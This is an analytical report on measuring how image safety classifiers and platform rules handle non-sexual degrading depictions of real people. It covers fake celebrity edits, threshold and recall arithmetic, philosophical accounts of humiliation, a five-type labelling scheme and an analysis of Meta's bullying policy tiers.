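# Measuring how safety classifiers handle degrading but non-sexual depictions of real people

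## What degrading depictions are and how safety classifiers work

A degrading depiction is an image or video that presents a person as debased, ridiculous or repulsive. Some are sexual, but others show the person soiled, disfigured, turned into an animal or behaving absurdly, with no nudity, blood or slurs. Companies that run image generators and social networks screen content with safety classifiers, which are models that score a prompt, image or video against prohibited categories. Those categories centre on sex, violence and hate, so it is unclear how many non-sexual degrading depictions they cover.

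In November 2026, an account on X posted two sets of fake paparazzi photographs of the singer Miley Cyrus, a week apart. Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, tracked down the originals. In the first set, posted on 2 November, Cyrus looks emaciated, and the account blamed a divorce in the caption. Somebody had edited real photographs in which she looks normal. In the second, posted on 9 November, she is several sizes larger, and the account asked in the caption how her body had changed so fast. Somebody had put Cyrus's face on a photograph of the writer and actress Lena Dunham. Dupré found numerous accounts doing the same to other celebrities, apparently for the money that X pays verified accounts when their posts go viral.

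Nobody in these pictures is naked or injured, and no symbol or gesture attacks a group, so it is unclear whether a classifier should flag them and on what grounds. For example, the unedited Dunham photograph is an ordinary street shot of a woman. Replacing her face with another woman's and adding a mocking caption turns it into ridicule, although the body is the same. A classifier that flagged the fake because of the body would have to flag the original too.

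The problem concerns identifiable people, meaning real people, famous or not, whom viewers can recognise from the face, name, caption or context. Rhone (2026), in *Nonsexual deepfake images should have real consequences under Georgia law*, describes a fake photograph of Bianca Motley Broom, the mayor of College Park, Georgia, kissing a man who is not her husband. Georgia has a law against AI-generated intimate images made without consent, but Rhone, a newspaper columnist, thinks it probably does not cover this picture because nobody in it is nude. Intimate imagery has its own laws and a separate category in most lists of harms, and it matters here only as a contrast.

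Exposing the photographs as fake did not end the matter for the mayor either. According to Rhone, a council member later said at a public meeting that she was "appalled as a married woman" by them. This kind of injury is called dignitary harm, the wrong of being treated or shown as having lower standing, whether or not anyone is deceived or loses money.

### Where the classifiers sit

A classifier can check for a picture like the Cyrus edits at four points: when the user types a prompt, when the user uploads a photograph to edit, when the generator finishes the new image, and when somebody posts it. The company behind the generator controls the first three checks, and the platform where the image is posted controls the last.

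OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safety checks on a current image generator. A language model checks each request against policy before the image model receives it, and refuses those it judges to be violations. A second model, trained to reason about images and policy, then checks the text and any uploaded image, and later checks the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI also analyses the uploaded image and the prompt together to find malicious edits. This matters for degrading depictions because a classifier cannot tell from a street photograph alone that the user wants to "make her look starved".

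Video needs more checks of the same kind because the degradation can lie in what the person says or does over several seconds, as in the AI-generated videos of Martin Luther King Jr., while a single frame may look harmless. For Sora 2, its 2025 video generator, OpenAI ran safety models over prompts, output frames, audio transcripts, comments and written descriptions of the scene.

Anyone who runs a freely downloadable image model on their own computer can avoid all of the generator's checks. The only remaining safeguard is then moderation by the platform where the image is posted, and Dupré describes X as doing little moderation.

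### One decision from input to action

OpenAI's moderation service for software developers is a useful example because its documentation shows each step. The developer sends a text, an image or both. For each of thirteen categories, the model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 that expresses its confidence that the content belongs there. It also returns one overall flag. In OpenAI's own example, a still from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. The developer's application then determines whether to block the content, send it to a human reviewer, act against the account, or let the content through.

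If a developer sends the emaciated Cyrus picture without its caption, the service can't check it for harassment. Only six of the thirteen categories accept images, and they cover self-harm, sexual content and violence. Harassment, the category whose name fits best, accepts only text. The service still returns a harassment score of 0, which is easy to misread as a finding that the picture harasses nobody. Adding the caption would let the service check the words for harassment, but the caption, "Some broken bonds change you forever, and it shows", contains no insult.

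A system uses a threshold to turn a classifier's score into an action. The threshold is the score at which the system starts to treat content as a violation. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with a spam filter. A model may give an email a 0.75 probability of being spam, but someone still has to choose the cut-off that sends mail to the spam folder.

Microsoft's filters use four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) instead of a continuous score, and they happen to contain a worked case for the Cyrus picture. In the image definitions that Microsoft publishes for its Azure OpenAI service, "emaciated individuals" appear at the low level of the self-harm category, while "low body fat" counts as safe. The default threshold for image generation models is medium. An emaciated figure rated low would therefore pass. Yet Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models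 sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers a different way of deploying models, gives low as the default for image models, and there the filter would block the same picture with the same rating. (A low threshold blocks the most, although the settings table that Microsoft provides labels it "least restrictive".)

These conclusions are based on the written definitions, and the model might rate the actual picture differently. Even if the classifier blocked the picture, this would be an incidental catch, meaning that it flagged a degrading depiction for some other reason, in this case a resemblance to self-harm. The picture of the larger Cyrus doesn't resemble self-harm, so the classifier could block one post and allow the other, even though both came from the same account and had the same target and purpose.

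Platforms similarly separate the score from the action. Meta (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system that decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a review team.

### Policy, taxonomy and classifier

People often say that "the filter" missed something, but the cause may be the policy, the harm taxonomy or the classifier. A policy is the set of rules, written by people, on what users may make or post. A harm taxonomy is the list of categories, with definitions, that a classifier or a benchmark uses. The classifier is the trained model that scores content. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explicitly separates the policy from the classifier, with staff continuing to write the policies while AI systems take over more of the enforcement.

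If the policy permits a picture, a classifier that lets it through has worked correctly, and better training will change nothing.

A category gap exists when the policy prohibits a picture but no category describes it. These gaps can be hard to identify. Microsoft's hate category includes "personal appearance and body size" and bullying, which seems to cover the picture of the larger Cyrus. But the detailed definitions for images refer to mocking "identity groups" and have no entry for body size, so two careful readers could disagree about whether the category applies to a picture that alters one singer's body.

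A detection gap occurs when a classifier misses content that one of its categories describes. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its content safety service warns that the service may fail on images that are unclear "or that have been edited", and may be unable to judge content in context. Altered photographs of celebrities are edited images, though the warning may refer to cruder tampering.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In its guide to handling errors, Microsoft tells customers to compare the flagged or missed content with the category definitions, then adjust the severity setting, and create a custom category if the ready-made ones are not enough. It attributes any remaining error to "a policy definition or model issue". A customer who skipped the comparison could keep adjusting the severity setting for a category that never covered the content.

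How closely a classifier is tied to its taxonomy depends on its design. Older moderation services learn a fixed set of labels. Newer ones built on language models handle nuance better, but according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), they usually still inherit the limits of the fixed list they were trained on. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the rules as text when it runs, so the operator can change them without retraining. ShieldGemma, a safety model built on Google's Gemma 2, is of this type. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes it as taking a piece of content and a written policy, giving a probability that the content violates the policy, and counting anything over 0.5 as a violation. An operator could close a category gap by adding a paragraph to the policy, but if the model applied that paragraph poorly, the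 result would be a detection gap.

Some classifiers, such as the text moderation model WildGuard, report whether a request is harmful but not which category of harm it falls under. *Policy Over Purpose* calls this design policy opacity. If an image classifier worked the same way, a tester could not tell whether it flagged an image for being degrading or for some other reason.

### Recall, false positive rate and the threshold

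Recall and the false positive rate measure how well a classifier handles this material. Recall is the share of degrading depictions that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless depictions that it flags. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* gives the formula for the false positive rate as false positives divided by all actual negatives.

Take an invented test set of 100 degrading depictions and 400 harmless pictures, and run one classifier on it at two thresholds.

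| Threshold | Degrading depictions flagged | Harmless pictures flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 of 100 | 8 of 400 | 30% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 400 | 60% | 15% |

Both rows show the same model. Lowering its threshold doubles recall but also makes it flag more than seven times as many harmless pictures. A recall figure therefore means little without the threshold and the false positive rate.

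False positives are a bigger problem on a real platform, where degrading depictions are rare. If one upload in a thousand is degrading, a million uploads contain 1,000 of them. At the higher cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would flag 300 of those, along with about 20,000 harmless pictures. At 0.2, it would flag 600, along with about 150,000 harmless pictures. Meta describes the same dilemma between removing millions of legitimate posts when the technology is too aggressive and missing small variations of a banned post when it is not aggressive enough.

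Companies publish figures that can be mistaken for recall. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, so a platform that correctly removed ten posts and missed a million that broke the rules would score 100%. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a measure that combines precision and recall for its moderation model. On text, the model scores 0.832 out of 1 for harassment and 0.875 for violence, but the document has no accuracy figures for images.

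OpenAI tested its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, with prompts meant to produce prohibited pictures. It put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to trick the system and several other kinds of prompt. For one of the two models, 1.64% of the prompts in that category led to an unsafe picture that the safeguards would not have stopped. But about three quarters of the prompts had produced a safe picture anyway, and among the rest, the share was roughly 6%. The published numbers do not show how many of these pictures depicted real people. Automated labels also decided which pictures counted as unsafe, so if the labelling rules treat a clothed but humiliating picture as safe, it is not counted as a miss.

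### What the picture leaves out

Whether a depiction is degrading often depends on information outside the image. To recognise the second Cyrus fake as an attack on Cyrus, a system has to know whose face it is and roughly what she looks like. Companies have reasons, including privacy, to keep their models from naming faces, and Microsoft lists identifying individuals among the risks it filters in chat models that accept images. Its control for depictions of public figures applies to prompts but not to finished pictures. That control can use the singer's name if the request includes it, but it has much less information when a user uploads a photograph with the instruction "make her heavier". The mayor of a small city may not count as a public figure for such a filter.

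Consent is even harder for a classifier to determine. A comedian may commission a picture of himself as a pig for a tour poster, and a schoolchild's classmates may make the same kind of picture to torment her. The two images could be equally grotesque, and a classifier given only the images would have no basis for treating them differently.

People can often establish whether the scene happened, but they use evidence from outside the picture. An earlier fake of a gaunt Cyrus circulated in May 2025. For Lead Stories' *Miley Cyrus Before-And-After Uses FAKE Image To Ask 'What Happened' To Her* (2025), fact-checkers looked at photographs of the singer from the same period, found none that resembled it, and used tools that detect AI-generated images. Dupré needed a reverse-image search to get from Cyrus back to Dunham. Provenance marks make this easier where they survive. OpenAI, for example,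 attaches metadata and an invisible watermark to the images its generator makes. Such a mark can show that a picture came from an AI tool, but not whether it degrades anyone, because a friendly caricature carries the same mark.

Platforms partly fill this gap with user reports. Meta explains in the bullying section of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that bullying is "highly personal by nature" and harder to detect with technology than other violations, so it also relies on people to report it. Its estimate of how common bullying is counts only cases a reviewer can judge without a deeper understanding of context. The estimate would probably leave out a photograph whose cruelty is apparent only to someone who knows what the woman in it really looks like.

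## Defining degradation so that people can label it

Before anyone can measure how many degrading depictions a classifier catches, people have to sort a set of pictures into degrading and harmless ones. Ideally, two strangers would label the same picture the same way. The words "debased, ridiculous or repulsive" are too loose for that, because viewers disagree about what is ridicule and what is teasing. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain what is wrong with degrading someone, but they disagree about which pictures would count.

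### Accounts of the wrong

The philosopher Avishai Margalit argued in *The Decent Society* (1996) that a society is decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes Margalit's three senses of humiliation: treating people as beasts, machines or subhumans; acting in ways that show or cause a loss of basic control; and rejecting a person from the "Family of Man". A picture of a colleague as a pig fits the first sense. A picture of a man who has wet himself fits the second less closely, because Margalit mainly had in mind control over a person's vital interests. The picture of the larger Miley Cyrus fits none of the three well.

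Margalit also holds that humiliation requires a "sound reason" for feeling humiliated, whether or not the person feels that way. Lukes objects that this only postpones the difficulty. Everyone agrees that prisoners have a sound reason when their guards treat them as animals, but in disputed cases people disagree about whether the reason is sound. Labellers would face much the same problem. Margalit offers a tiebreaker, which is to presume that vulnerable minorities interpret gestures directed at them correctly, but this is little help when the target is a singer or a mayor.

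In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans, which means treating someone as having lower moral worth from a position that gives the treatment some force. Whether an act demeans depends on what it means in its social setting, and neither the actor's intention nor the target's feelings settles it. Hellman was writing about unequal treatment of groups, but the idea also applies to the Cyrus pictures. Making a singer look heavier works as an insult only because many people already look down on heavier women, so a labeller who marked every picture of a large body as degrading would be repeating the insult.

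James Laing, a philosopher at Edinburgh, argues in *The harm of humiliation* that humiliation consists in how a person is made to appear to others. He starts with an episode in Proust in which an actress plants friends in a theatre to laugh at a nervous young singer until the manager brings down the curtain. The audience sees the singer as laughable and pathetic, in a way liable to make her feel worthless and small. Laing doubts that anyone can give necessary and sufficient conditions for this. Still, his account is the most useful of these to labellers, because they can look at how a picture makes a person appear.

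Courts often dismiss privacy claims when nobody has lost money or suffered a physical injury. *Privacy Harms* (2022), by the American privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, lists several other kinds of harm, including damage to reputation, emotional distress and loss of control over one's personal information. Solove's earlier *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006) is more relevant to degrading pictures. Its category of exposure covers revealing a person's grief, injury, nudity or bodily functions, and its category of distortion covers spreading false or misleading information about someone. A fabricated picture of a politician who has soiled himself combines the two, because it shows a bodily function and falsely suggests that the incident happened.

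*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) argues that the morality of a deepfake depends on whether the person portrayed would object, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The person's objection matters most, because people's faces and voices are part of their identity, and using realistic copies against their will interferes with it. De Ruiter defends a right against having one's image or voice manipulated in "hyper-realistic footage" to which one would object, not a right to control everything others show. This right therefore excludes crude drawings, but it extends well beyond degradation because it covers flattering fakes that the person doesn't want.

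In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe illocutionary harm, which happens when someone illegitimately forces a person to speak. They illustrate it with a story, which they think is almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide protested that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he wanted to make the man deny it. In their modern version, the rumour becomes a deepfake, and the politician ends up denying it on live television even though most viewers guess that it is fake. The example is sexual, but a video of a politician barking at voters could also force a public denial.

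### Deception, an audience and the target's distress

Most of these accounts do not require a degrading picture to deceive viewers or distress its target, so labellers do not have to find out who believed the picture or interview the target.

| Account | Must viewers be deceived? | Must there be an audience? | Must the target be distressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit | No | No, only someone who humiliates | No, a sound reason is enough |
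| Hellman | No | No | No |
| Laing | No | Yes, at least one observer | No |
| Citron and Solove | No, for most kinds of harm | For damage to reputation | For emotional harm only |
| De Ruiter | No, but it counts against the fake | No | No, but the target would have to object |
| Rini and Cohen, on forced denial | No | Yes, people whose reaction creates the pressure | No |

A case from research on sexual deepfakes also shows that a fake can do serious damage without fooling many people. *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* (Mahr, 2026) describes a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub that few people believed but that still set off a flood of abuse and rape threats. Non-sexual fakes may provoke less abuse.

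The accounts are more evenly split on whether an audience is necessary. De Ruiter thinks a pornographic deepfake wrongs the person in it even if nobody else ever sees it, while Laing requires an observer. Rini and Cohen describe a different scenario, in which the only viewer who matters is the target: somebody shows a woman faked videos of her own past until she stops trusting her memory. They cite an experiment by Nash and Wade in which participants saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game and were willing to sign false confessions. The disagreement matters less for labelling than it might seem, because labellers can assume that somebody will see every picture. That assumption is safe for anything a platform screens and reasonable for most of what an image generator produces.

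Philosophers and psychologists disagree about the role of distress in humiliation. Laing distinguishes being humiliated from feeling humiliated. He thinks a man who believes everyone is laughing with him when they are laughing at him is still harmed, perhaps more than a man who notices a milder humiliation. Daniel Statman, in *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect*, objects that tying humiliation to human dignity makes it "too detached from psychological reality", and proposes a more down-to-earth account.

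Psychologists mostly study the feeling of humiliation. In *Conceptualising humiliation* (2017), Elshout, Nelissen and van Beest identified 61 features that people associate with the experience, some much more central than others. Typically, a person feels powerless, small and inferior after being brought down in front of an audience, and considers this unfair. This doesn't mean that humiliation requires an audience, but when there is one, its behaviour seems to matter. Otten and colleagues (2017) used EEG to record participants' brain activity while they read insults and compliments, and a laughing crowd strengthened the response to the insults.

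Fernández, Saguy and Halperin (2015) found that people feel humiliated when they take a devaluation to heart but also think it unjust. Someone who knows that a photograph of them is fake may take it less to heart, and may feel angry rather than humiliated. People also differ in how badly the same event hurts them. *Humiliation*, an analysis written for forensic clinicians and lawyers, describes personality factors that make the harm worse.

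The depicted person's feelings are good evidence of harm but a poor basis for a label. If labels depended on distress, the same kind of picture would be labelled degrading when it showed a sensitive person and harmless when it showed a thick-skinned one, and no classifier could detect the difference. It is more practical to label how the picture presents the person and to study the harm separately.

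### The case against the label

Ridicule is meant to lower people, and democracies have good reasons to protect it when its targets are powerful. The best-known statement of this principle is the United States Supreme Court's decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In 1983 Hustler, a pornographic magazine, printed a parody of a liqueur advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister and conservative campaigner, appeared to describe drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom of the page labeled it a parody. A jury found that no reasonable reader would take it as fact and rejected Falwell's libel claim, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

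The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover damages for distress over such a publication without proving a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. In the Court's opinion, Chief Justice Rehnquist reviewed the history of American political cartoons, including an early one that showed George Washington as an ass and others that used Lincoln's gangling posture and Franklin Roosevelt's jutting jaw. A labelling guide might list these as animal comparisons and exaggerated bodies, and a classifier trained to block those categories would have blocked some of the cartoons the Court was defending.

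In Rehnquist's opinion, the Court accepted that Hustler's parody was much cruder than those cartoons, but doubted that any principled standard could separate them. It said "outrageous" has "an inherent subjectiveness about it" that would let jurors punish speech because they disliked it. "Degrading" is subjective in the same way. Lukes makes a related point that symbols are open to competing interpretations. If labellers disagree along political lines, a classifier's measured recall may depend mostly on whose politicians appear in the test set. The people best placed to demand the removal of unflattering pictures are also often those with lawyers and press offices.

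I would not dismiss this objection, and some of it survives every reply.

One reply to the Court's objection is that labelling a picture doesn't remove it. A researcher can record that a cartoon shows a president as an ass, and a platform can still decide that presidents have to put up with it. The jury in Falwell's case had to make one decision about both the insult and the penalty, whereas a test set can separate the description from the decision about what to do. This only helps if people keep the two separate in practice. The Court's objection would apply in full to a company that automatically blocked any picture with the label.

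It also matters that the decision concerned a public figure and a parody that nobody could take as fact. A fourteen-year-old whose classmates circulate a picture of her as a pig is not taking part in political debate. A photorealistic fake of a mayor may convey a false statement of fact, which the drawing of Washington could not. But Rini and Cohen argue that a fake can harm its target even if nobody believes it, so whether a picture could be taken as fact does not determine whether it is harmful.

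Subjectivity is the hardest problem. Labellers can avoid some of it by identifying details in the picture, such as a pig's snout or a wet patch on someone's trousers, instead of asking whether the picture outrages them. They will still have to judge what those details mean. When they can't, "cannot tell" is a more honest label than a guess. How much labellers disagree is also worth reporting.

### How Meta defines mocking

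Companies already have to turn vague words into instructions for moderators. One such instruction became public through the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. The Board's *Image of gender-based violence* concerns a May 2021 post in which a Facebook user in Iraq shared a photograph of a woman with bruises on her face and body. The caption, which had laughing emojis throughout, joked that she had written to her husband asking for a veil, that a typing error turned the word into "donkey", which looks similar in Arabic, and that she deserved the beating that followed. The woman was a Syrian activist who had been beaten by people believed to be affiliated with the Assad regime.

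The post stayed up for nearly two years and drew about 20,000 views. In February 2023 a user reported it three times under the rule on violence and incitement, and Meta's system closed the reports without human review, as it does when nobody gets to a report within 48 hours. Meta removed the post only after the Board took up the case.

Under Meta's internal guidance, which the Oversight Board quotes, any attempt to joke about a person or thing, laugh at them or "degrade" them counts as mocking. This would be a poor guide on its own, because it leaves "degrade" undefined and the word "attempt" requires moderators to judge intention. It works better in context because the rule applies it to a specific subject. At the time of the post's review, Meta prohibited mocking the death or serious physical injury of private individuals and people with limited fame, so a moderator could look for an injury,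 then for a joke about it. Other labelling rules should likewise pair a judgement about attitude with something visible.

In this case, the Oversight Board reached its finding by reading the caption together with the image, because the photograph alone shows an injured woman and nothing in it mocks her. A violence classifier might have flagged the post because of the bruises rather than the mockery, but it would then have flagged the same photograph in a news report about the attack.

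The Board also found that the bullying rule would not have covered the post if the woman had been unidentifiable or the picture had shown a fictional character. It called this a gap, because a post can make violence against women seem normal without naming anyone. But a test of depictions of real people can sensibly require that the person be identifiable. Pictures that degrade a whole group are a different problem, and many belong with hate speech.

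### A labelling guide with five types

A labeller first checks that the picture shows an identifiable person and is not sexual. If so, the labeller looks for any of five types of degradation. A type applies only if the labeller can name the feature that supports it and the picture and caption together present the person as debased, ridiculous or repulsive.

| Type | What the labeller must be able to point to | Example | Not enough alone |
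|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bodily-function humiliation | The person soiled, vomiting, drooling or incontinent | A councillor at a lectern in wet trousers | Sweat after a race |
| 2. Altered body or face | A change from the person's real appearance, and a caption or style that makes a spectacle of it | The emaciated or enlarged Cyrus, with the captions | A large, thin, old or disabled body |
| 3. Likening to an animal or object | Animal or object features on the person, or a direct comparison | A colleague with a pig's snout in a trough | A child in a cat costume |
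| 4. Staged scene of submission or disgrace | The person begging, grovelling, under arrest or caught in conduct that others would condemn | The mayor kissing a man who is not her husband | Kneeling in prayer |
| 5. Invented ridiculous conduct | Absurd or incompetent behaviour that the person did not engage in | A judge in robes eating soup with her hands in court | A comedian's usual clowning |

These types are a practical compromise between the accounts. Likening a person to an animal comes almost directly from Margalit, and bodily-function humiliation overlaps with what Solove calls exposure. The altered body is the hardest of the five to label reliably because the labeller needs to know what the person really looks like, so a test set should supply an ordinary photograph of each person for comparison. Types 4 and 5 can overlap, and a labeller may choose both. Type 4 shows the person beneath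 someone else or in disgrace, while in type 5 the person merely looks foolish.

Labellers should also note whether the degrading element is in the picture, the caption, or the difference from the person's normal appearance. In the example of the larger Cyrus, it is in the caption and the difference, because the body is Lena Dunham's. Without this note, a researcher might blame an image classifier for missing something that wasn't in the image.

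Four other facts belong in separate columns because they affect whether a depiction is wrong or should be removed, but not what it shows.

Labellers can record the target as a private individual, a public figure or something in between, and mark children separately. Meta's category of "limited scope public figures" is a useful middle option, covering people known mainly for activism or journalism and those who became famous involuntarily. The Syrian activist fits this category. If status is recorded, a platform that allows harsh mockery of politicians can leave politicians out of the count without relabelling anything.

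Annotators can rate realism on a scale from photorealistic through visibly edited to drawn, and separately note any disclaimer that the picture is fake. De Ruiter's right applies only to realistic pictures. The disclaimer needs its own note because a realistic picture can carry one, as in the Falwell parody, which combined a real photograph with absurd text and a disclaimer.

Labellers will usually mark consent as "unknown". De Ruiter looks for actual consent, or at least the absence of known or likely disapproval, and suggests asking the next of kin when the person is dead. Labellers can rarely make these checks, but they can record documented evidence, such as a public complaint. They should not infer consent from a smile, because an image model may have generated it.

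Labels for apparent purpose include ridicule, political criticism, affection, money and "cannot tell". As de Ruiter points out, the person who makes a fake and the person who spreads it may have different intentions, so labellers should record whose purpose they mean. The accounts posting the Cyrus fakes apparently wanted money. If degradation required malice, their pictures would be excluded from the test set, even though they show her just as a malicious post would.

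### Caricature and unwanted affection

Suppose a woman asks an image generator to draw her grandfather as a walrus for his birthday card, with his large moustache and his favourite armchair. The right label is "not degrading", with affection as the apparent purpose, because the drawing makes him look comfortable and a little grand, and nothing in it makes him repulsive or contemptible. A careless labeller would mark it as type 3 because he has animal features.

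If she instead drew him as a walrus lying in its own filth, the label would be "degrading", even if he had asked for the drawing and hung it in the hall. Labellers would use the consent and purpose columns to record why it need not be removed. This will sound odd to anyone who uses "degrading" to mean "wrong", so labeller training should probably begin with such an example. Some caricatures will fall between the two drawings. Laing's distinction between laughing with someone and laughing at them is the right one, but a picture often doesn't show which is intended.

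A case in Singapore falls near the other edge of the definition, because the images are plainly unwelcome but may not be degrading. Stomp's *S’pore man targeted by former schoolmate who posted AI images of them* (2026) reports that a single man, called Luke to protect his identity, learned around December 2025 that a former schoolmate was posting pictures of the two of them as a couple with a baby. He had last seen her about 15 years earlier. Some images showed them on dates, and others showed her pregnant. One, captioned "My boys", was made from a photograph of Luke posing with a cake and shows him holding a newborn.

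The woman had also used pictures of Luke's sister's small children. Luke had trouble sleeping and concentrating at work and filed a police report, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singaporean man traumatised over ex-schoolmate’s AI photos of them as family* (2026). The woman told his sister she had done it out of love.

None of the five types fits these pictures. Luke looks like a contented father, and a stranger would think no less of him. Yet the pictures wrong him on de Ruiter's account, because they are realistic and he objects to them. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, would reach the same conclusion from a person's interest in having authority over how their image is used, without having to show harm. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* separates control over how one is presented from control over the relationships that others build on the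 likeness. That paper is about interactive simulations, but the distinction describes Luke's complaint well, because the woman invented a relationship with him. His sister even had to make something like a forced denial, explaining publicly on Threads, a social network, what had happened to him.

The label should still be "not degrading", and annotators should record the lack of consent and Luke's distress. Otherwise a test would count every pleasant family photograph the classifier allowed as missed degradation, and the score could be improved only by blocking such photographs. Stalking and impersonation need separate rules because they depend on who is posting and how often.

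The label might change if the picture showed a different man. The same picture of a Catholic priest holding "his" newborn would be a scene of disgrace, because priests take vows of celibacy and many viewers would take it as proof that he had broken his. Similarly, the mayor's fake kiss is scandalous only to people who know that she is married to somebody else. Labellers therefore need a line or two about who the person is, especially for type 4.

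## Checking what platform and AI company rules prohibit

A labeller can mark a picture as degrading without checking whether any rule prohibits it, but someone testing a classifier has to check, because letting a permitted picture through is not a miss. Companies publish their rules, but applying them often requires information that isn't in the picture.

A tester can split each rule in a policy into the content it covers, the people it protects and the trigger, which is anything else that must happen before the company will act. Sometimes the post alone is enough, and sometimes the person in the picture has to complain or the poster has to have tagged them. The tester can then put the rules in a grid, with types of content as rows, groups of people as columns and a trigger in each cell. If a cell is empty, the policy permits that kind of picture of that group.

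On Facebook, Meta's bullying rules prohibit the picture of the colleague with a pig's snout in a trough if she is a private adult, assuming that pigs count as animals "culturally perceived as inferior". The rules permit it if she is a senator. If the picture shows the colleague with a lion's mane instead of a snout, they prohibit it only if she reports it herself.

### Meta's four tiers

These distinctions come from *Bullying and Harassment*, Meta's policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In the introduction, Meta promises to remove content "meant to degrade or shame" private individuals. That promise is broader than the rules, which list specific items in four tiers, and many degrading pictures match none of them.

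The tiers depend on who the target is. Meta defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers, and people who receive substantial news coverage. City officials are not on the list, so the mayor of College Park would count only if she had enough followers or coverage. Limited scope public figures, such as the Syrian activist, are a separate category.

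Tier 1 protects everyone, including presidents. Most of it concerns matters such as unwanted contact, calls for suicide and attacks on victims of sexual assault. It also prohibits "derogatory sexualized drawings or digitally created/altered content", whether or not anyone complains. For non-sexual pictures, the most important item is a ban on content that degrades or expresses disgust toward people shown menstruating, urinating, vomiting or defecating, or just afterwards. This covers much of what the labelling guide calls bodily-function humiliation, and it would protect the councillor in wet trousers. Since the person only has to be "depicted" in that state, the ban appears to include fakes. But it names only four bodily functions, so it would not cover a picture of the same councillor drooling or smeared with mud.

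Tier 1 also prohibits "statements of inferiority about physical appearance", but this protects adult public figures only if someone purposefully exposes them to the statement, for example by tagging them. Miley Cyrus is a public figure under Meta's definition, so the rule would not have protected her if the account on X had posted its fakes on Facebook without tagging her. Even with a tag, the rule might not have applied, because neither caption contains an outright insult.

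Tier 2 adds protections for minors, private adults and limited scope public figures, including a ban on dehumanising comparisons, written or visual, to inferior animals, diseases, and objects including "trash, filth, feces". This gives fairly good coverage of depictions that liken a person to an animal or object. Meta also prohibits content manipulated to draw negative attention to "specific physical characteristics", with the nose and ear as examples. That plainly covers an enlarged nose but may not cover a whole body made heavier. Tier 2 also prohibits degrading someone who is shown being physically bullied, but this only partly covers scenes of submission, because a man begging on his knees isn't necessarily being physically bullied.

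Meta's Tier 3 rules protect private minors, private adults and minors who became famous involuntarily, but private adults must report the content themselves. The rules prohibit, among other things, claims about romantic involvement, expressions of contempt or disgust, and negative claims about character or ability. If Luke's former schoolmate had posted her family pictures on Facebook, he could have reported them as claims about romantic involvement, even though they don't degrade him. The mayor could not have reported the fake kiss on the same grounds if Meta considered her a public figure.

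Items on a second list in Tier 3 require a report from the target, even when the target is a child. One of them, "unwanted manipulated imagery", is the only item in the policy that refers to altered pictures in general. However, its placement beside comparisons to tigers and lions and "neutral or positive physical descriptions" makes it look like a rule for pictures that somebody merely dislikes.

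Tier 4 of Meta's bullying policy protects only private minors and prohibits, among other things, allegations of criminal behaviour. A fake photograph of a sixteen-year-old in handcuffs would probably violate it. A similar fake of a private adult might not violate the bullying policy at all, because Meta exempts criminal allegations against adults from its ban on negative character claims.

No tier specifically lists invented ridiculous conduct, such as the judge eating soup with her hands in court. If the judge were a private adult, she could report it as a negative claim about her ability or as unwanted manipulated imagery, but she could do neither as a public figure.

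Small changes in a policy's wording can move a picture from one cell to another, so a tester should keep a dated copy of the policy. An older version of the Tier 1 item on sexualised content referred to "photoshop or drawings". The Oversight Board asked Meta to replace "photoshop" with a broader term and "derogatory" with "non-consensual", but the current wording includes only the first change. The policy also excludes people who died before 1900, such as George Washington.

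### Why a classifier can't enforce a rule that needs a report

Suppose a man's friends edit a photograph to make him bald and post it on his birthday, and he laughs. A month later a stranger posts the same file with the same caption, and he reports it. Under Meta's rule on manipulated imagery, the first post is allowed, but his report may make the second a violation. As with consent, a classifier can't detect this difference from the picture or caption. The report doesn't even exist when the classifier runs, because he can only make it after the post goes up.

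*Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, an Oversight Board decision from June 2026, gives Meta's reasons for requiring a report. Meta told the Board that manipulated imagery of this kind is not evidently derogatory or offensive, so it treats a report from the target as a sign that the target didn't consent. It considers derogatory sexualised pictures inherently unwanted and needs no report to act on them. It generally doesn't rely on reports from people who claim to act for someone else, because it can't reliably verify them. These reasons are sensible, since most edited pictures of private people are probably jokes among friends, and pranksters could abuse a system that removed pictures on a stranger's word.

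But the requirement means the target must learn that the picture exists, find it and report it. This is hard for people who have left the platform.

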